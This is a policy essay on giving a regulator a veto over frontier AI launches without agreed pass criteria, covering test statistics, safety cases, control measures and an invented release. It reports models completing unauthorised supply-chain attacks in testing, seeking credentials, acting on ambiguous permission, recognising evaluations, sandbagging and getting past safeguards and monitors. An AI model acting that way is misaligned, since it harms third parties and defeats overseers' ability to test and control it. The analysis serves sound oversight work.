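The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, recommends reassessing high-risk systems after material changes but leaves open who could stop a release if a system failed. Unless someone has that power, a developer could treat a failed assessment as a warning and launch anyway. Parliament could follow the model of British nuclear law and require developers to get the institute's written permission before launching a frontier model in Britain, with a right of appeal to a specialist tribunal.

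That power would have limits too. Britain could ban a foreign developer from offering a model to British customers, but the developer could still release it elsewhere, and people in Britain could download any weights it published.

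## Whether an AI launch veto can work without agreed acceptance criteria

If Parliament gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) the power to refuse a launch, its staff would still have to decide which launches to refuse. No law in Britain or the United States sets the test results that a frontier model must achieve before release. China has numerical pass marks, but they mainly cover what a service tells ordinary users.

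The developers' own standards also rely on judgement. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. In 2026 OpenAI promised to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but it set no numerical threshold for either standard.

If there are no written criteria for passing a model, can a signer defend approving or refusing it to the developer, a court or the public as more than a personal opinion? Most company frameworks and draft laws already list similar dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking and models that escape human control. But there is no agreement on how much risk is too much, or on what evidence would show that a model is below that level.

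### A measurement with no pass mark

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. Such an attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

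A signer who thinks no model should do this would refuse both Astra and Sol. One who wants each model to be at least as safe as the last would refuse only Astra. A third might sign for both because the released versions have the filters switched on. All three positions are reasonable, and the signers have no agreed document for deciding which is right.

The percentages also don't measure how often customers would see such an attack. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 real tasks resembled the simulation, and that the filters stopped 99 of every 100 attacks. Astra would then complete an attack in about 3 of every 10 million tasks, or about three a day on a service that handled 10 million tasks a day. Those inputs are invented, and a signer would need real ones to judge what the 29.2 percent means for the public.

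AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. Astra also often asked permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some attacks, so Astra could be easier to supervise than its score suggests.

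### The case against a veto without criteria

The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A refusal without stated criteria looks arbitrary even if the official had good reasons. If an official refused Astra at 29.2 percent and approved a competitor's model at 20 percent, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the limit was 25 percent or the official preferred the competitor.

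Without agreed acceptance criteria, the developer also wouldn't know what to fix. If the limit were a 5 percent failure rate, it could keep training until the model passed. With no stated limit, it might spend two months reducing the rate to 8 percent and then be refused again. Developers may invest less in safety if no amount of it guarantees approval. A competitor that wanted to learn from OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra would have had the same problem.

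Commercial pressure makes the lack of agreed criteria a bigger problem, because a chief executive who wants to launch will ask the signer how much risk is too much. A limit that the signer proposes at that point doesn't help much. Before the Challenger launch, NASA officials disputed Thiokol's minimum temperature as soon as the engineers proposed it. They would have found it much harder to dispute a limit that both sides had accepted a year earlier.

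A vague veto power is also easy to use for purposes other than safety. The Cato Institute thinks that officials would probably punish companies they dislike, and that the danger is greater for AI because it produces speech. An official could delay a model because of its answers about an election and describe this as a safety problem. A company executive could also blame safety for a delay made for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from honest refusals unless they can compare the decision with a standard.

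The same objections apply to approvals. If nobody knows what the signer checked for, an approval gives the public little information, and the signer can't easily be blamed for approving a dangerous model. A developer might prefer this arrangement, since it could advertise the approval without meeting any particular requirement.

### The case for starting with judgement

American regulators approved airliners and reactors for years without a numerical limit on acceptable risk. But they had detailed engineering rules, and these technologies changed much more slowly than AI models do. This history is good evidence that a regulator can operate without such a limit, but weaker evidence that it will make good decisions.

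Putting the burden of proof on the company can largely replace a numerical limit. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide because Merrell hadn't supplied adequate evidence of safety, and she did so without deciding how many injuries would be acceptable. A signer reviewing Astra could have asked OpenAI for results with the filters on, and for tests of whether the model stopped when a person refused permission. If OpenAI had neither, the signer could have refused to sign without taking a view on whether 29.2 percent was too high.

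Putting the burden of proof on the developer doesn't entirely remove the need for criteria, because the signer still has to decide how much evidence is enough and could keep asking for more. But two reviewers are more likely to agree that an important test is missing than to agree on an acceptable number of deaths. The burden of proof is least useful when the developer has done everything the signer asked and the evidence shows a moderate risk. The signer then needs a limit on acceptable risk, or has to make a value judgement and admit it.

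Waiting for agreed numbers would also leave launch decisions to the developers in the meantime. Their executives rely on judgement too, and they have a financial interest in approving launches. The wait could be long, since the NRC took six years to adopt its safety goals. In December 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

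Judgements can turn into criteria over time. Courts decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care without a numerical definition of care, and surgeons learn from earlier rulings what courts expect. If a signer refused a model because nobody had tested it with its tools attached, and published that reason, other developers would know to run the test. This works only if signers publish their reasons and treat similar models alike.

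I think it is better to start with judgement than to wait for agreed criteria, mainly because waiting would mean having no veto for the next few years. But this argument supports a power to refuse launches when evidence is missing much better than it supports a general power to refuse any launch that seems too risky.

### How many clean tests would prove a limit

A government could choose a number, for example by requiring a developer to show that its model takes seriously unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The developer could run the model many times and count the failures, but finding none would not prove that the true rate was zero, just as a drug trial that finds no rare side effects does not prove that there are none.

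If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce one only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

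p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

The cost depends on the length of the task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run of AISI's hardest hacking test took about 15 hours and used $168 of computing. The table uses $168 as the price of each trial.

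| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at $168 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About $500,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About $5 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | About $5 billion |

A frontier developer can afford $5 million, and with 1,000 trials running at a time, the testing would take about 19 days, most of a four-week review. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handled a million tasks a day could still have 100 failures a day. For the worst harms, testing alone can't come close to showing that the risk is within a sensible limit. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, a yearly limit of one in ten million, would take about 30 million years of testing without a failure to demonstrate.

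The formula also shows that a short clean record proves little. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit its published percentages, GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would be consistent with a true rate of about 6 percent, close to the rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why clean tests can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer could reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has only about 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 percent.

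A model that recognises tests causes a bigger problem. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials provide information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean record of any length provides no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

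In practice the developer doesn't know the 90 percent either. It can search the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on this point within a week of publication. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the remaining failures and the signs that the model noticed its evaluations.

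Adversaries also break the assumption, because they don't pick questions at random. Suppose a filter fails on 1 in 10,000 attempts to bypass it. A person who automates 10,000 varied attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. After a success, they can reuse whatever worked, so the filter's failure rate on their next request is close to 100 percent. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025, says that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some bypass. The time its experts took to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

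The hours experts need to break an AI system's safeguards are a better measure of protection against attackers than a failure rate. A signer could require, for example, that a skilled team fail to break the safeguards in 500 hours. That number would also need agreement, and it would become outdated as attackers improved their tools.

A developer could also combine the failure rates of separate layers of protection, as aircraft engineers do with parts. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, and they fail independently, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks will get past both. Showing that each layer meets the 1 in 100 rate would take only about 300 trials per layer without a miss. But attackers look for requests that defeat both layers, and two safeguards trained on similar data may miss the same attacks, so the chance of a joint failure could be many times higher.

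### Substitutes for a number

A regulator can require particular steps instead of a particular result. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for alerts about its models' behaviour during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Nobody has to estimate a probability, because uncertainty is enough reason to pause. But staff who are behind schedule could dismiss an alert on weak evidence before the 30 minutes are up, or make the detector less sensitive. Someone outside the project could recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts. A developer can also complete almost any required step badly, for example by giving testers only one day with the model.

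A signer could instead require each model to be no worse than the last one. British regulators used a version of this rule for Concorde, but they had a long accident record to compare it with. AI developers have to compare test results, and the answer depends on the test. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, while AISI found it more than four times as likely to complete an unauthorised attack. Both findings can be true, as results from one OpenAI simulation suggest. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, yet Astra more often searched for credentials, such as passwords.

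Without agreed acceptance criteria, a developer could pass by choosing favourable tests, or by combining scores across many categories so that improvements in minor ones hide a decline in an important one. Small declines can also accumulate, as they can with changes to a reactor. If each model's failure rate may be up to 10 percent higher than the last one's, the rate after ten releases could be 2.6 times the original. The signer could prevent this by comparing every model with the same earlier one, but that comparison wouldn't account for the greater damage a more capable model can do each time it fails.

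Most company frameworks use capability triggers, which link a dangerous ability to named safeguards. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, the model's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using it against well-protected critical systems. The trigger is fairly concrete, but the signer still has to judge what counts as "robustly" preventing misuse.

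The developer can also avoid the trigger by putting little effort into testing. AISI has found that limiting an AI agent's computing can change its measured abilities, so a tight limit can make a model look safer. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI took five months to build its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor solved the test in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A trigger with several difficulty levels would have given the developer more warning.

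A safety case gives the person signing off an argument to challenge. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its models, and Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, is examining four related claims, quoted by thezvi: training did not reward subversion (secretly working against the developer), tough tests don't bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it. A reviewer can disprove the claim about internal use by finding one attempt in the logs, without first deciding on an acceptable rate.

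The developer can make a safety case easier to defend by narrowing its scope, choosing the evidence, or defining "attempted" so that awkward incidents don't count. A reviewer who sees only the finished document may miss these choices. Safety cases for frontier AI are also new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them as nascent, and Buhl and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities. For such a model, an honest reviewer might have to reject every case.

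Finally, the signer could be required to give public reasons, as the Cato Institute wants. This would constrain the signer more than the developer, but both can exploit it. A signer can invent a respectable reason for a political decision or repeat a standard paragraph that fits any model. A developer can fix only the flaw the signer describes and leave similar ones alone. For example, Anthropic's new classifier after the Fable 5 order blocked the reported jailbreak almost every time, but that result doesn't show how well it would block others. The signer should therefore explain the type of weakness as well as the example, and test the next version with attacks the developer hasn't seen.

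These substitutes would work better together, because a trick that satisfies one can fail another. If a developer switches to easier tests to look no worse than its last model, the reviewer of the safety case can ask why it changed them. A signer who must publish reasons would also have to explain why one developer's evidence was enough and another's wasn't. Combining the substitutes wouldn't settle borderline cases, but it would make a refusal much easier to defend than the Fable 5 order was.

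### Work on common thresholds

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm, and developers must show that their products are safe enough. AI companies mostly watch for a loosely defined condition and may then take a loosely defined action. The contrast is real, but standards in the older industries are somewhat less clear-cut than this suggests. The NRC's safety goals, for example, are not binding.

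In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki did not specify what milestone would let developers cross a limit, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters' reporting in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026).

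OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, adds that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company accepts that interpreting any shared standard will need some judgement.

Perplexity is attractive because developers already measure it, and a smooth measure can give warning before a model gains a dangerous ability. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do. A developer can improve a model through reinforcement learning or give it better tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The score also depends on which text the developer uses. A common perplexity limit would need at least the same secret test set for every developer and an independent party to run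 the test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants a legal standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". His proposals, reported in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, include government-approved tests, outside audits that could block a deployment, and a ban on training or deploying more capable models that don't meet matching safety standards, which someone would still have to write.

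Anthropic's draft bill would leave part of the job of setting acceptance criteria to judges. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says the aim is to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and "insufficient safeguards" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A court would be harder to pressure than a commerce secretary, and its rulings could gradually define "insufficient". But few judges know how to assess a model's safeguards, and each ruling might concern a model that the developer had already replaced.

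The British government has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles behind the standards, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify what results a model must achieve to pass. AISI is well placed to suggest such criteria because it tests models from several developers. Before each test, it could publish the failure rate it would consider too high, so that developers could dispute the limit before anyone knew which models would fail.

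## Which features carry over to AI launches

Published limits would be only one part of a sign-off. Several researchers have tried to design the rest by copying a whole regulatory regime from aviation or medicine. They did most of this work in 2023 and 2024, before the US government had forced a frontier model off the market, and later events have tested some of their assumptions.

### Plans to copy a whole regime

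Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who also studied the FDA's deadlines, took a cautious view in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an essay he marked as preliminary. He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. This definition excludes business permits that anyone can buy, which require no experiment, and voluntary safety tests, which carry no veto.

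Drugs are unusually easy to regulate this way. Every patient receives the same molecule, so a regulator can combine results from thousands of patients. One company is responsible for the drug, trials are hard to hide, and doctors know most of the ways a drug can cause harm and how to measure them. Carpenter thought frontier AI might lack several of these conditions. Anyone who cheaply adapts a model creates a slightly different product, and may have no connection with the company that built the original. A small laboratory might also train a new model without the regulator noticing.

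Carpenter still thought governments could begin by making developers register and report harms, use the reports to learn which harms to count, and add approval later. He published a revised version with Carson Ezell in August 2024. The reporting laws that California and New York have since passed resemble his first step.

*Certified Safe*, which appeared in the same month, is more optimistic and proposes a detailed procedure. Before training, the developer would predict the model's score at each checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), with a margin of error. A board of officials and independent experts would compare the predictions with the results. If the model did far better than expected, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and tighten security, and the board could pause training. Developers would have a reason to predict accurately, because guessing too high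 would mean paying for unnecessary security and guessing too low would risk a pause.

The regulator would meanwhile write the list of requirements for that model, known in aviation as a certification basis. Aviation requirements are very specific: once a twin-engine airliner reaches 400 feet after take-off, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI regulator could do the same for a model with a new ability, such as using websites without help. It would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, perhaps without revealing which ones in advance.

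Parts of the plan have aged badly. It cites the fact that American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010 as evidence that the FAA's process works, but that figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad on the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The plan also expected a new generation of models every year or two, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Its threshold for regulation, 10^26 computing operations, came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, still consider the aviation process a useful scheme for AI, though they acknowledge that people use language models and airliners for very different purposes.

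Two policy groups studied the drug regulator. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe Before Sale*. Carpenter quotes its recommendation that regulators should have strong powers to require evidence from both the developers of general models and the companies that deploy them. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, consulted former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, and took no position on whether to create a new agency. It thought drug-style approval would suit finished applications much better than general models. For general models, it suggested compulsory documentation and perhaps the methods that financial regulators use against risks that spread from bank to bank.

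It also recommended that companies have to prove their products work. AI policy concentrates on harm, and a regulator with no evidence of benefit can't judge whether a risk is worth taking. Such proof would help regulators judge ordinary products, but a benefit to a developer's customers is a poor reason to accept a danger to everyone else.

In July 2024 the AI Now Institute's leaders thought compulsory checks before sale were a distant prospect. Two years later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and chose the first customers for GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the institute, had warned that licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". The Cato Institute's complaints about the informal version of licensing suggest that even opponents may want some of its procedures.

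### No fixed use, hostile users and no failure record

A company sells a drug for a named disease, while people use the same AI model to write poems, run code and plan holidays. Aircraft approval is a closer precedent, because the FAA approves an aircraft for a range of weights, speeds and conditions even though its maker doesn't know every route it will fly. A signer could likewise approve an AI service for stated tools and users, and test it against a list of harms. *Certified Safe* proposes categories of deployment, so that a model for a laboratory's trusted staff would face different requirements from one open to the public.

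The list can still miss a harm that nobody has imagined. Carpenter borrows the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. He suggests "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps helped by AI, describe accidents in detail before they happen, much as armies run war games. He adds that a frightening story alone shouldn't justify the strictest rule, and that the exercise should include how people would respond. Imagining an accident is also not enough to prevent it. The owner of the Fukushima plant estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it had not raised the plant's defences when the tsunami hit in 2011.

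Hostile users are a harder problem because, unlike equipment failures, they look for weaknesses, but nuclear regulation also covers attackers. The NRC describes the armed group that a plant must be able to repel, and about every three years a mock force attacks each plant to test its guards. An AI criterion could likewise specify an attacker's skill, time and equipment. Carpenter describes a 2023 experiment in which an automated attacker often broke a model's safeguards in fewer than 20 attempts. AISI has since found that its experts need hours instead of minutes to break safeguards, so measuring the effort an attack takes can show progress.

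Carpenter suggests that resistance to such attacks could serve as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the harm itself, as tumour size stands in for survival in cancer trials. The aducanumab dispute shows the risk, since a drug can remove plaques without clearly helping patients. A model could resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. Attackers can also share a successful method with thousands of people in an hour, which an armed group can't do with a hole in a fence. A signer should therefore treat a pass as temporary and require further attack testing after release.

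The lack of failure rates affects the mathematics of approval. Carpenter illustrates this with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time *t* is the sum of the harms from each accident:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of accidents so far and each Y is the cost of one accident. If accidents happen at a steady average rate of λ a year, the expected total is:

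E[X(t)] = λ × t × E[Y]

A drug regulator can estimate how often a drug damages the liver and how much harm that does. Nobody has a good estimate of either for an AI that escapes human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an accident happens once in 1,000 years. The expected loss is 0.05 deaths a year if it kills 50 people on average, and 5,000 a year if it kills five million. A regulator could know the accident rate exactly and still misjudge the expected deaths by a factor of 100,000.

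AI's short safety record is a good objection to a numerical limit on catastrophes, but not to sign-off itself, since aircraft and reactors also needed approval before they had long safety records. An AI regulator could begin with smaller failures that it can count, such as a model using a password without permission. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to a central database. After a few years, the regulator would have measured rates for these failures, though it would still have to judge the risk of catastrophe without a measured rate.

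### Early harm, slow reviews and rivals abroad

In 2026, models escaped and did harm before they were released, which is an argument for requiring approval earlier, as other industries do with experimental certificates and construction permits. *Certified Safe* also warns that a spy who copies the weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. Its plan would let developers train a model only in data centres secure enough for that model's expected abilities. A regulator might detect large training runs by the computing power and electricity they need. The plan also recommends better protection for whistleblowers, to help expose secret use of models inside a company.

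Speed is a more serious difficulty. Even Mark and Scher, who favour government power to restrict dangerous models, concede that administrative procedure may prove too slow for AI. However, writing a regulation takes much longer than reviewing a product under one. Congress could write the procedure and the kinds of harm covered into the law, and let the regulator update its tests through guidance. The FAA's advisory circulars work this way, describing accepted methods of compliance without changing the rule.

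*Certified Safe* proposes saving more time by settling the tests while the model is still in training and checking each result as soon as it arrives. Developers also partly choose how often they release models. If each approval took a month, they would probably combine several small improvements into one larger release. They would need fewer reviews, but each new model would differ more from the one before it, making surprises more likely.

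A national sign-off doesn't bind developers in other countries, but it can cover the products they sell in the country that requires it. Airbus needs FAA approval before American airlines can fly its aircraft, and foreign drug makers need FDA approval to sell their drugs in the United States. Strict rules in one country don't always lower standards elsewhere. Carpenter points out that Europe once approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States, then moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter.

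Amodei also warns that AI laboratories might move to lenient countries, and that a dangerous model could harm people far beyond the country that allowed it. Agreement between governments therefore matters more for AI than for drugs. Without such agreement, a cautious country could lose its lead to a careless one, so he wants international cooperation as well as national rules.

### The free-speech objection

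In the United States, a licence for AI models may restrict speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because weights instruct a computer and no human reads them as an argument. They think it probably does protect the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people produce with a model. When they wrote, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the First Amendment protects software or AI output. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, so the two have a reason to look for a lawful way to halt it.

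Courts would probably treat licensing of AI launches as an "administrative prior restraint", a rule that someone must get permission before speaking. Courts allow such rules if they include four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June order against Claude Fable 5 had no published standard, so it would have struggled to meet the first requirement. A licence that an official could withhold indefinitely by not responding would fail the promptness requirement, even though blocking a product until it is approved works well for drugs.

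Putting the burden of proof on the government is the most awkward safeguard to apply to AI launches, because sign-off requires the developer to prove its case. One solution is to divide the burden. The developer would give the regulator evidence that the model met each published criterion. If the regulator refused approval, it would have to show a court that this evidence fell short, but not that the model was dangerous. American courts might not accept this, since the doctrine that puts the burden on the government comes from cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner challenged a film censor.

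If a court saw the tests as a restriction on particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, the government would also have to show that it had a compelling interest and that the rule was narrow. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from training terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without proof of an imminent attack. They think a limit on help with biological weapons would have a better chance in court than one based on the risk of losing control of an AI, which some judges may find too speculative. The First Amendment doesn't apply in Britain or the European Union, but clear standards and prompt decisions would be sensible there too.

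### Seven features of a sign-off

These replies support copying particular features more than they support copying a whole regime.

| Feature | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Named signer | With changes | A company can appoint an officer now, but no profession trains or disciplines AI signers. The officer should certify updates against a public body's approval, not decide alone that a model is safe. |
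| Separate reporting line | As it is | It depends on who pays and manages the signer, which a company can change without any advance in AI testing. |
| Release held by default | With changes | It suits much more capable models. The signer needs a firm deadline, and small, reversible updates need a faster route. |
| Change control | With changes | Engineers can often calculate what a new part will do, but developers have to test new weights to find out. |
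| Conditional approval | As it is for models on the developer's servers; not yet for open weights | The developer can limit users, tools and time on its own service, but can't control copies. |
| Published reasons | With changes | The signer has to leave out details that would help attackers, but should still describe the type of weakness. |
| Power to withdraw | As it is for models on the developer's servers; not yet for open weights | Anthropic switched Fable off within hours. Nobody can recall a file from strangers' computers. |

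A separate reporting line is probably the easiest feature to copy, but it would achieve little at a company whose founder controls the board. There, the signer would need a legal right to take an objection to the regulator.

Conditional approvals are hard to enforce. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company runs another study, but Carpenter reports that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. A conditional approval for an AI model should therefore expire on a fixed date. If the developer hadn't produced the missing evidence by then, it would have to stop the service without officials having to start a case against it.

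### One invented release from start to finish

Every name, date and number in this example is invented. A developer called Calder wants to release Calder 5, which is much more capable than its last model. The law gives a public regulator 28 days to review such models, and makes a safety officer at Calder certify later updates. Six months earlier, after hearing from developers, the regulator published these criteria:

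| Criterion | Invented limit | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A skilled team finds no general way past the safeguards in 500 hours | None found | Pass |
| Unauthorised actions, tasks of up to one hour | At most 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence | 0 in 3,000 tasks | Pass |
| Unauthorised actions, tasks of up to 24 hours | At most 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence | 9 in 3,000 tasks | Fail |
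| Monitoring | Catches at least 475 of 500 planted violations | Caught 490 | Pass |

In the nine failures, the model used passwords it had come across but had not been given. The true failure rate on long tasks could be as high as about 1 in 190, so the result isn't borderline.

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer that fails a requirement can supply more evidence, change the model or ask for approval of a different deployment. Calder first supplies more evidence. Its engineers show that the model had noticed it was in a simulation in five of the nine failures, and argue that it might have been more careful in real life. The regulator replies that the model may also have recognised some of the tests it passed as simulations, and behaved better because of it. Calder can't discount recognised tests only when the model fails them. On day 28, the regulator refuses approval and publishes its reasons,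 but leaves out how the model found the passwords.

Calder's chief executive asks an independent appeals panel to override the refusal. A competitor is about to launch, and Calder expects to lose $30 million a week. The panel may consider only whether the regulator applied its published criterion correctly, so it can't take the lost income into account. Ten days later, the panel upholds the refusal. The chief executive also calls the technology minister, who has no power to approve the model and has to publish a note of the conversation.

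Calder then asks for a narrower approval while it retrains the model. The regulator allows a 90-day release for tasks of up to one hour. The model must stay on Calder's own servers and may handle no more than 20,000 tasks a day. At the highest failure rate the criterion allows, the model would take 20 unauthorised actions a day. If the monitor missed 2 percent of them, as it did in the test, about 36 would go unnoticed over the 90 days. The regulator accepts this because most of these actions would be minor and Calder could reverse them, but it would not accept the same number of unnoticed attempts to build a weapon.

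The approval also requires Calder to switch the service off within an hour, and investigate afterwards, if the monitor detects more than 140 unauthorised actions in a week (1 in 1,000 tasks). For five weeks the monitor finds about 30 a week, which is some evidence that the tests were realistic. In the sixth week it finds 171, and the safety officer turns off the service that afternoon. The officer does not need to ask the chief executive or prove that anyone has suffered harm.

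The investigation takes 12 days. Calder's weights and safeguards hadn't changed. Several customers had written software that restarted the model every hour with notes from the previous session, so it was in effect doing the 24-hour tasks that the regulator had refused to approve. The condition had limited the length of each session, but nobody had thought to limit the whole job. The regulator rewrites the condition, and Calder blocks the customers' method before restarting the service.

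Before the 90 days run out, Calder submits the retrained model. The regulator writes new long tasks that Calder hasn't seen, and the model fails one in 5,000, which just meets the limit. Because the weights are new, the regulator also repeats the biological weapons tests and the short tasks before it approves longer use. If Calder had published the original weights on the first day, customers could have kept running 24-hour tasks, and the safety officer could not have stopped them.
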